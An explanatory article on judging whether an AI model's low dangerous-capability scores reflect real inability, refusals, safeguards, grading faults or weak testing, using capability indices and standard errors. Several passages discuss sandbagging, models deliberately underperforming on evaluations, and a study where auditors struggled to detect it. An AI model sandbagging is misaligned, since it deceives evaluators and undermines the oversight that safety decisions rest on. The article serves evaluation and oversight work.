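# Legitimate reasons an AI model scores below its predicted dangerous-capability level

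## What it means for a model to score below its predicted level

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can help cause severe harm, such as by exploiting a software flaw or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Developers of the most capable language models run these tests before release and report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. They also run the model on ordinary benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks in coding, mathematics, science and other fields. Abilities in different fields tend to rise together, so a model's benchmark scores give a fair idea of how it will score on dangerous-capability tests.

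Sometimes a model's reported score is well below its predicted level. The testing may have been weak, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. There are also innocent explanations, such as the model refusing the tasks or never having learned the hazardous material. A reviewer (anyone outside the developer's testing team who judges the reported scores) has to work out which of these explains the score.

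### What the tests measure and what depends on them

The tests vary a lot in form, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.8 covers much of the range. In CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model gets a general description of a known weakness in a real open-source program and has to reproduce it. The score is the share of 1,507 such tasks that the model solves on its first attempt. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable build of V8, a JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write an exploit. An automatic scorer then counts how many of sixteen capabilities the exploit achieves. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 22.1% on it, and Opus 4.8 got 47%.

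None of these scores measures harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. Anthropic words its thresholds in roughly this way. For example, a model crosses the lower biological and chemical threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. Test scores are evidence of whether a model can do this.

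This judgement matters because developers widely use dangerous-capability tests to trigger conditional safety plans, which require the developer to take specified steps before proceeding if a model has a given capability (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to a small number of partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to its cyber abilities, which included finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

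Low results can also affect how a developer tests and safeguards a model. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not push the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so it ran only automated biological tests on the newer model, with no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful help) and no trials with human participants. That may well have been a sensible use of effort, but if a low estimate is wrong, the developer may apply lighter safeguards and also skip the testing that would have exposed the error.

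### From a general index to a predicted score

A reviewer needs something to compare a score with before calling it low. A general capability index provides a basis for comparison by giving each model a single number, statistically estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind it.

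They had two problems to solve. Benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, and most models have taken only some of them. Their solution borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how sharply scores rise as models improve. In the form that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, a logistic curve links the three:

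expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve from 0% towards 100%. The expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Statisticians estimate the C, D and α values jointly by searching for those that best reproduce the published scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is enough because models share benchmarks. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and a third model both have scores on another, then B links all three to the same scale. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least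 four scores to get a value.

Once fitted, the formula can also be used to predict a model's benchmark score from its ECI. Epoch AI assigns WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 is predicted to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at ECI 150 is predicted to score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point increase in general capability therefore raises the predicted score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a reviewer can't predict a score without knowing the benchmark's slope.

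The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so predicting a model's score on a dangerous-capability test also requires estimating the test's difficulty and slope from the scores of other models that took it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for cyber by refitting the whole ECI model with 34 additional cyber benchmarks, then estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The resulting Cyber ECI is on roughly the same scale as the general one. In Epoch AI's mathematics example, a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 handles mathematics as well as one would expect of a model at 160, and does less well elsewhere. A cyber shortfall is the reverse case, in which a model's Cyber ECI is below its general ECI.

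The approach also works for measures that aren't percentages. Ho and colleagues fitted a line that predicts time horizon from capability, where time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The line accounted for 85% of the variance. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* applies the same idea to a single new model.

The AECI in that title is Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It warns that the AECI is not comparable with the public ECI because the internal and external data overlap little. Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 an AECI of 155.5, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives a public ECI of 160. Anthropic's figure is based on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

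A reviewer who confuses a benchmark's difficulty with the model's ECI can miss a real shortfall. For example, a model at ECI 160 should score 72% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 155.5 on Epoch AI's scale. If the reviewer enters 155.5 into the formula instead of 160, the prediction drops to 50%, and a model that scored 50% would appear to match its prediction when it actually fell 22 points short.

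The AECI allows predictions within its own scale. A chart in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card marks the AECI values at which a model should score 25%, 50% and 75% on each of a handful of benchmarks. The 50% mark is the benchmark's difficulty. Under the logistic formula, the slope is about 2.2 divided by the distance between the 25% and 75% marks. An outsider can use the difficulty and slope to rebuild the curve for any benchmark on the chart and predict a model's score from its AECI value.

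### Measuring the shortfall

The shortfall is the predicted score minus the reported score, when the reported score is lower. On its own it is hard to interpret, because some benchmarks give much noisier results than others. Eighteen missing points might be routine on one test and very odd on another. The usual remedy is to divide by the typical size of a prediction error, which gives the standardised residual:

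standardised residual = (reported score − predicted score) / typical prediction error

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer uses a model's general index to predict a score of 60% on a cyber test, but the developer reports 42%. Predictions for this test are usually off by about 8 percentage points. The 18-point shortfall is 2.25 times that typical error, which gives a standardised residual of (42 − 60) / 8 = −2.25. Whether this is more than ordinary variation depends on how prediction errors are distributed and how many tests the reviewer has checked.

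The typical error can be calculated from Epoch AI's model, which includes a noise term, σ, for each benchmark. The standard deviation around a predicted score μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). This equals σ at a prediction of 50% and shrinks to 0.6σ at 90%, because a score that close to the ceiling has less room to vary. In the invented example, a typical error of 8 points at a prediction of 60% corresponds to a σ of just over 8 points. That is not unusual, since Epoch AI assumes before fitting the data that a middling benchmark has a σ of around 10 points.

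The gap between a model's predicted and actual scores can be informative even when nothing is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that their predictions were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. Gaps can also be large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores over time, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A lead that large in one domain makes it plausible that another model simply lags.

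### Two gaps inside one shortfall

What the reviewer really wants to know is what the model can do. Call this its true ability: the score that it would reach on the same test if testers got its best performance out of it. Nobody observes this number directly. Testers approach it through elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, attempts, computing budget and fine-tuning that they use to bring out a model's best. With true ability in the picture, the shortfall splits in two:

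predicted − reported = (predicted − true ability) + (true ability − reported)

The ability gap is the predicted score minus the model's true ability. It is positive when the model is worse at the task than predicted from its general index. The measurement gap is the true ability minus the reported score, and it is positive when the model could have done better than the developer reported.

In the invented example, the model scored 42%, which is 18 points below its predicted level. If its true ability is 45%, the ability gap is 15 points and the measurement gap is 3, so the score is close to the truth. If its true ability is 58%, the ability gap is 2 points and the measurement gap is 16, so the score badly understates the model's ability. The true ability could even be 70%, above the prediction, in which case the ability gap is −10 points and the measurement gap is 28. The standardised residual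 is −2.25 in all three cases, so the reviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Four innocent causes can contribute to the ability gap. The developer may have filtered hazardous material out of the training data, successfully removed the knowledge later by unlearning, or trained the model harder in other domains. The model may also be uneven, which is common. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems as "jagged", good at some difficult tasks and poor at some easier ones. The ability gap also includes any error in the prediction, because the predicted score is only an estimate.

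Refusals, weak testing and sandbagging lower a model's score by widening the measurement gap. Refusals and safeguards can make that gap very large. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym vulnerabilities without safeguards and 1.0% with them. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, reproduced 73.1% without safeguards and 7.1% with them, so anyone who had only the figures with safeguards would conclude that the newer model was weaker.

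Weak testing, or under-elicitation, includes mundane faults such as a bad grading script. One test measured whether models could design DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, a generally stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic believes the automatic grader wrongly marked down a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

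Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) notes that most detection methods try to recover the hidden ability, and that methods for recognising the underperformance from the answers alone remain underdeveloped. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, and a second team had to separate the sandbagging ones from the benign ones. In the first phase, the second team studied transcripts, varied the prompts and probed the models' internal activations for signs of deception, but classified only one of the five models correctly.

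The index itself comes from test scores, and Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the computing power available for each answer, and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If a developer tests badly across the board and its own scores dominate the data, the model's general index will be too low. The predicted scores will then be too low as well, and no shortfall will appear on the dangerous tests. The same happens if a model sandbags on every test. A shortfall is therefore a sign that something differs between the dangerous test and the ordinary ones, but the absence of a shortfall is less reassuring than it seems.

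### Two senses of "legitimate"

People use "legitimate" for a low score in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is that the score has an innocent explanation, meaning that nobody tested carelessly and neither the developer nor the model hid anything. The other is that the score is accurate, meaning that the model can't do much better.

A low score can have a legitimate explanation without showing that the model lacks the ability. Suppose the model in the example scored 42% because it declined a third of the tasks. That explanation is innocent and arguably creditable, since developers train models to decline such requests, but it leaves the ability unknown. Without the refusals, the model might have scored 45%, or 70%. If the developer had instead filtered the relevant material out of the training data, 42% might be about all the model can do.

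Testing a model with its safeguards on is useful because it shows what a user of the deployed product would get. But developers write their thresholds in terms of ability, and safeguards can fail. Anthropic, for example, pays a bounty to people who find holes in its classifiers, prepares responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and guards against theft of the model's weights. A thief with the weights would not have to run the classifiers. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only version, the same model without refusal training. Its score is a much better measure of ability than the safety-trained version's score.

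The innocent explanations come to five:

- Refusals lower a score when the safety-trained version declines tasks, or when classifiers block them, and the scorer counts each one as a failure.
- Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material before the model first trains, so that the model has little chance to learn it.
- Unlearning is further training meant to take out knowledge that the model has already acquired, and it makes a low score accurate only if the knowledge is gone and not just harder to reach.
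- Training choices lower a score when the developer puts less effort into the tested domain than into the domains that dominate the general index.
- Uneven ability is what remains when a model happens to be weaker in one domain than its average suggests, without anybody having aimed at that result.

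## Checking whether the shortfall exceeds ordinary variation

Before looking for any of these causes, a reviewer should check whether the shortfall is larger than ordinary variation. Models often score above or below their predictions because tests have a limited number of questions, graders make mistakes, and no model is equally good at everything.

The number of tests the reviewer looks at also matters. The invented model that scored 42% had a standardised residual of −2.25. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a residual that low occurs about 1.2% of the time on any one test. But system cards contain many scores, and the chance of at least one such shortfall is about 12% across ten unrelated tests and about 22% across twenty. A reviewer who reads a whole system card and picks out the lowest score therefore has much weaker evidence than one who chose the test in advance.

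### Sampling noise

A model that gets 47% on one set of virology questions might get 44% or 51% on another set that is just as hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The reported score is then an estimate of what the model would score on the whole pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the typical size of the error in that estimate (the standard error) depends on the pass rate p and the number of questions n:

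standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

To use the formula on the Virology Capabilities Test, a reviewer needs the number of questions. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped to develop the test, reports 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Anthropic describes its version as multimodal, so a reviewer can reasonably assume that it used all 322. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47.0%, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and an interval from about 41.5% to 52.5%.

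Opus 4.7 scored 50% on the same test, three points higher than the newer model, even though Anthropic gives it a lower AECI (154.1 against 155.5). The standard error of a difference between two scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 3.9 points here. The gap is less than one standard error, so it is very weak evidence about which model knows more virology.

The AECI gap is also small, which implies only a small gap in the score. Mythos Preview has an AECI of 158.3 and scored 57.4%. A straight line from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview puts Opus 4.8 at 52.5%, just 2.5 points above its predecessor. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5 points below this rough prediction. The combined standard error of the three scores is about 3.5 points, so the shortfall is 1.6 standard errors, which is within ordinary variation by the usual threshold of 1.96.

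Question-level data could change this verdict. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and a reviewer who compares them question by question can remove the noise that they share. If r is the correlation between two models' scores on individual questions, Miller's formula for the paired comparison is:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r is 0.5 for each pair among the three models, the standard error of the 5.5-point shortfall drops to about 2.4 points. The shortfall is then 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Pairing requires question-level scores, which developers have, but outsiders usually have only the totals and are left with the wider margin of error.

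The real margin can also be wider than the simple formula suggests because test questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. A model that gets one question in a group wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for this on three ordinary benchmarks and found them 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as the simple ones. The 322 virology questions came from at most 68 experts, nearly five questions each on average, and one expert's questions may well be related. If allowing for this made the standard error 1.9 times as large, it would be 5.2 points for Opus 4.8 instead of 2.8.

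A model can also answer the same question differently on two runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running each question several times reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

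Many dangerous-capability tests are smaller than the full virology test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) tested gpt-oss, which can't read images, on the 101 text-only virology questions and a 70-question set called World-class Biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used 82 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The table applies the simple formula to tests of these sizes and to CyberGym.

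| Test | Questions or tasks | Standard error at a 50% pass rate | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-class Biology | 70 | 6.0 points | ±11.7 points |
| Protocol questions | 82 | 5.5 points | ±10.8 points |
| Virology, text only | 101 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| Virology, full set | 322 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

An eight-point shortfall on World-class Biology could easily be due to chance, but sampling variation could not explain a shortfall of that size on CyberGym. Even the 5.7-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 on CyberGym without safeguards is 3.7 standard errors, though it is not much larger than the shortfall on the virology test.

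Developers don't always publish the figures a reader needs for this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting such tests, to compare three reports from spring 2025. All three included some version of the virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for it, but the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 did not. When a report omits the intervals, a reader can estimate a rough one from the number of questions.

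### Scoring faults

Sampling noise can't explain every strange score. In the DNA-screening test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Ten cases are too few for the standard-error formula, which gives zero for a score of 0 out of 10. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, cited in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), advise against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

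With so few cases, it is better to calculate the probabilities directly. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty, so the zero alone is weak evidence. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence. If both had the same success rate and had seven successes between them, one of them would have all seven only about three times in a thousand. This calculation treats the ten pathogens as independent cases, which they may not be, but even then the difference would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

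Anthropic mainly blames the grading script, and the published subscores fit this explanation fairly well. The test has five criteria, and the two models have these scores:

| Criterion | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mythos Preview scores at least as high as Opus 4.8 on every criterion except criterion 4, where it scores far lower. A general weakness would probably have lowered several scores. Either a fault in how the script handles that criterion or a real weakness in a single step would produce this pattern, so someone would have to read the model's answers and grade them by hand to determine which it is.

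Anthropic discusses the result because Opus 4.8 outscored a stronger model, which seemed to conflict with its conclusion that Opus 4.8 was no more dangerous. If the same script had also caused Opus 4.8 to score zero, there would have been no conflict to explain. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of any score at or near zero from a capable model, even if it agrees with the developer's other results. Anthropic also ran the test on Opus 4.8 without changing the test, and says it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that has stopped relying on a test can leave known faults in the published scores.

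The choice of measure can have a similar effect. In another of Anthropic's tests, models ranked biological sequences by a measured property and were scored on the correlation between their ranking and the true one. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768 over all the sequences, but over the top 5% they scored −0.029 and 0.214. Anthropic argues that the top of the ranking matters more in practice because those are the sequences somebody would develop. That seems right, but Anthropic added the narrower measure after the original one had put the weaker model ahead, and a reviewer should give less weight to a measure chosen after the results were known.

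When a language model grades a test, the score may also depend on which model does the grading and how its instructions are worded. The usual standard error doesn't account for this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones in safety and ideology applications, so the corrected margins were roughly two to three times as wide. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the reported error without removing the error that comes from the grader. Multiple-choice tests such as the virology test avoid the problem, but open-answer tests scored with a rubric may not.

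The simplest mistake is to compare scores from different versions of a test. The virology test has open-answer and multiple-choice formats. Developers have used multiple-choice questions with one correct option, and also a harder version in which the model must select every correct option. Some use only the text questions. If a reviewer predicts a score from models that took an easier version, the new model will fall short only because the format changed.

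### Uneven capability profiles

Even if the score is precise and the grading is sound, the model may be worse at this particular task than its general index suggests. How often that happens depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this with principal component analysis, a method for summarising many scores with a few numbers. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then another, at right angles to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Epoch AI used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, took each model's best result across its reasoning settings, and estimated missing scores from similar entries in the data.

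The largest component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI calls this component general capability. The rest of the variance comes from other factors, including noise.

Epoch AI named the next component "Claudiness". It has positive weights for tests in which a model works through tasks with a computer or other tools, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI then compared the components with those the same analysis finds in random data of the same shape. General capability was far above the random level, Claudiness was borderline, and the remaining components looked like noise. The case for Claudiness therefore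 rests partly on its plausibility, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding and tool use.

If Claudiness is real, it could lower a Claude model's virology score. About 69% of the questions in the full virology test include an image, so a model that reads images badly could lose marks even if it knows the virology. The latest Claude model in Epoch AI's list is Claude Opus 4, and later ones may have caught up. A developer could check by reporting scores on the image and text questions separately.

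Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. One underlying ability might drive them all, or developers might work on every skill at once. The data would look much the same either way until a developer neglected a skill. If one ability mostly drives the scores, a large shortfall in one domain should be rare. If developers have to improve each skill separately, a model could easily fall behind in a domain that nobody worked on. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component weak evidence for the second explanation.

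Correlations between benchmarks are consistent with either picture. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories (one passage on its page swaps these two figures). The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

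These correlations allow less precise predictions than they seem to. As a rough guide, a correlation of r leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of the spread in one measure unexplained by the other. That is 44% of the spread at 0.90 and 73% at 0.68. At 0.46, the bottom of the ECI's range, it is 89%, so the index would be nearly useless for predicting that benchmark. The ECI's correlations are also inflated, because the index includes the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared it with. The four categories in the analysis were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so it provides little evidence about virology or cyberattacks in particular.

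Correlations between benchmarks may also be a less reliable guide when the model is new. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark because the later ones are better at everything, which raises the correlations. A reviewer usually wants to compare a new model with other recent ones, which are much closer in general ability, so differences between skills matter more.

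*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a pattern like this over time. It applied principal component analysis to four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, separately for models from different periods. The general component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Krakauer calls the findings provisional. The earlier group had eight models and the later one only four, so a single unusual model could account for most of the change. The change is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence on its own.

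One response is to give each model several abilities in place of one. In a simple version with two, the formula for the expected score becomes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ − D)))

A hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a slope of 0.1, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for two skills. A model with an ability of 150 in both skills should score 50%. A model with 155 in the heavily weighted skill and 145 in the other should score 57%, and a model with the reverse profile should score 43%. All three have the same average ability, so an index built on that average would predict 50% for each.

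*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) develops a more sophisticated model of this kind using results from a public leaderboard of open models. Kearns argues that when researchers extract abilities from benchmark scores in the standard way, the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns's version treats size separately, as an influence on abilities, which in turn influence scores. It fitted the data better than the standard factor model and predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method based on size-related trends.

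If Kearns is right, a general index may partly measure how much a developer spent on a model, and be less informative about what the developer spent it on. But statistical models with several abilities need more data, because many combinations of abilities and weights can reproduce the same few scores. A reviewer with three or four biology scores for a new AI model can learn little from fitting a four-ability statistical model to them.

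A single index of general ability is enough to predict that a model far above its predecessors should also score well above them on a specialised test, but it can't reliably rank two models a few index points apart in virology. A reviewer should therefore estimate the typical prediction error from results on the specialised test itself, using recent models where there are enough of them. An error estimated from general benchmarks, or from the whole history of language models, will probably be too large or too small.

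### Testing whether the unevenness is genuine

A real weakness should show up more than once. If a model is bad at practical virology, it should do badly on other tests of practical virology, including those run by an outside organisation. Earlier models from the same developer often share the new model's data and training methods, so they may well show the weakness too.

Other biology tests are available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* used the virology test alongside tests of laboratory troubleshooting, basic molecular biology methods and knowledge of particular pathogens. SecureBio ran four question-and-answer tests on an unreleased model, including the virology test and two of the others. The Code World Model report plausibly shows real unevenness. Its model scored at or below other open models on both the virology test and the pathogen test, as one might expect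 of a model built for code, whether or not the developer intended that result.

Several modest shortfalls can be better evidence than a single large one. If three tests have independent errors, a reviewer can add the standardised residuals and divide by √3. Three residuals of −1.5 are unremarkable individually but combine to −2.6. One residual of −2.25 alongside residuals of 0 and +0.3 gives only −1.1, which suggests a problem with one test rather than a weakness in the skill. The errors are rarely independent, though. Tests from the same organisation tend to share a format, and if the errors correlate at 0.5, the three residuals of −1.5 combine to only −1.8. Tests that differ in form, such as multiple-choice questions and long tasks with tools, help reduce this problem.

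On two long virology tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 overall, against 0.81 and 0.94 for Mythos Preview. On nine general life-science tests, it beat Mythos Preview once, tied once and did slightly to moderately worse on the other seven. Gaps of this size are expected from a somewhat weaker model, so they don't point to a special weakness in biology.

TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a score of 48% on the virology test for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives 48.3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 then scored 50%, and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. The differences between successive models are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. But all four scores are within three points of each other, even though the models were getting stronger overall, which looks like a plateau. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, so the test itself doesn't impose a ceiling at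 50%. Poor image reading, refusals or a real gap in virology may be holding the Opus models back.

This also shows the limits of checking earlier models. A developer tends to reuse its testing methods as well as its training methods. If Anthropic's setup lowered the virology score of one Opus model, it could also lower the scores of the next three, and the models would appear to share a weakness that isn't real. Outside results are therefore stronger evidence, provided the outside testers used their own setup and tested a version that doesn't refuse the questions.

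The obvious objection is that "uneven ability" can excuse any low score. Every model is better at some tasks than others, so a developer can always say that its model happens to be bad at what the test measures. If a reviewer accepts this, comparing the score with a predicted one becomes pointless.

The objection fails because a typical prediction error calculated from other models' results already includes their unevenness. In the invented cyber example, the typical error was 8 points. If that test had 322 questions, sampling noise would account for only about 2.7 points. Independent errors combine as squares, so about 7.5 points would be left for everything else, presumably mostly unevenness. The residual of −2.25 therefore already allows for the unevenness of an ordinary model. A developer that still attributes the shortfall to uneven ability is claiming that its model is unusually uneven,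 and it should be able to show this on other tests.

A model that is weak at biology in general should struggle with harmless biology questions as well as hazardous ones. If it does badly only on the hazardous questions, and well on harmless ones that need similar knowledge, chance unevenness is a poor explanation. Refusals, filtered training data, unlearning and sandbagging would all fit that pattern better. Low scores on both kinds of question don't rule out refusal or sandbagging, since a model could do either across a whole subject. A shortfall that recurs is unlikely to come from bad luck or a one-off grading fault, but showing that the model lacks the ability requires other evidence, such as the pattern of its individual answers.

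If a skill has only one test, and no earlier model has taken it and no outside tester has run it, nobody can tell whether the developer is right that its model is uneven. A reviewer should then record the shortfall as unexplained and go on to the other causes, starting with refusals, which are usually the easiest to check.

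## Finding out whether refusals or safeguards lowered the score

Refusals can lower a model's dangerous-capability scores while barely affecting its general index. The index is based mainly on harmless coding, mathematics and science questions, which models rarely decline. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 0.36% of Anthropic's harmless requests even when they were on sensitive subjects. When requests were harmful or broke the company's usage policy, about 98% of its responses gave no harmful help. A question about growing a virus looks much more like a harmful request than a maths problem does, so a model trained to refuse can score lower on dangerous-capability tests without being less capable.

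### How a refusal becomes a zero

An automatic grader usually checks whether an answer is right or a task is complete. It has no separate mark for "declined", so a refusal gets the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model declines a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score is:

reported score = (1 − r) × a

The invented model scored 42% against a prediction of 60%. If it declined a third of the tasks, it solved 63% of those it attempted, slightly above its prediction. Refusals would then explain the whole shortfall, provided the model would have done about as well on the tasks it declined.

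The same arithmetic can rule refusals out. If the model declined fewer than 18% of the tasks, refusals can't fully explain an 18-point shortfall, even if the model would have solved every task it declined. If the declined tasks were of average difficulty, the model would have to decline 30% of all the tasks to lose 18 points. The refusal rate on the test itself is therefore the most useful number a developer can give a reviewer here, and sharing it reveals nothing hazardous.

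Open refusals are easy to count because the model writes that it won't help, but partial answers are harder to identify. Some developers train models to give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the specifics, an approach OpenAI calls safe completion. A grader with a rubric will mark such an answer down for missing details, and a reader may mistake it for an ordinary weak answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model might discuss the topic without picking an option.

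In long tasks with tools, a model can stop early because it is refusing to continue or because it has run out of approaches to try, and the score is the same either way. ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test scored out of sixteen, has a variant that prompts the model to continue if it tries to stop with budget left. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45 with these prompts and 5.02 without them. With the prompts, Claude Mythos Preview rose from 9.55 to 9.90 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. Early stopping doesn't seem to have lowered these models' scores much, although a generic prompt to continue may not work on a model that stopped because it was refusing the task.

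A blocking classifier is a separate system that monitors the exchange and can stop it even when the model would have helped. Anthropic's cyber classifiers block activities that are almost always harmful, such as developing computer worms, and high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits. By default, they allow work that is more often benign, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Blocks should therefore cluster in particular types of task, and the developer's logs should record them. The developer can also switch the classifier off and rerun the test on the same model, but removing the model's own refusals requires a different version of the model.

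### How much safeguards can lower a score

On CyberGym, safeguards cut the number of tasks Opus 4.8 solved from roughly 1,190 to 15, a drop of almost 99%. The drop for Opus 4.7 was about 90%.

Anthropic found the same thing in a test based on crashes in Firefox 147. The model has to turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets half credit for gaining control of a processor register, a step toward a working exploit. Each model had 250 trials.

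| Measure | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 4.7 without safeguards | Opus 4.7 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, vulnerabilities reproduced | 78.8% | 1.0% | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Firefox, at least half credit | 68.8% | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Running the Firefox test with safeguards on hides the fact that Opus 4.8 gets at least half credit about twice as often as its predecessor.

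Safeguards lowered the score less on OSS-Fuzz, another of Anthropic's tests, in which the model looks for an unknown flaw in fully patched software and tries to exploit it. Opus 4.8 reached the 0.4 mark, which requires writing data outside the memory it should have access to, on 18.1% of targets without safeguards and 4.9% with them. That is a 73% drop, compared with almost 99% on CyberGym. A reviewer therefore can't use the effect of safeguards on one test to correct the score on another.

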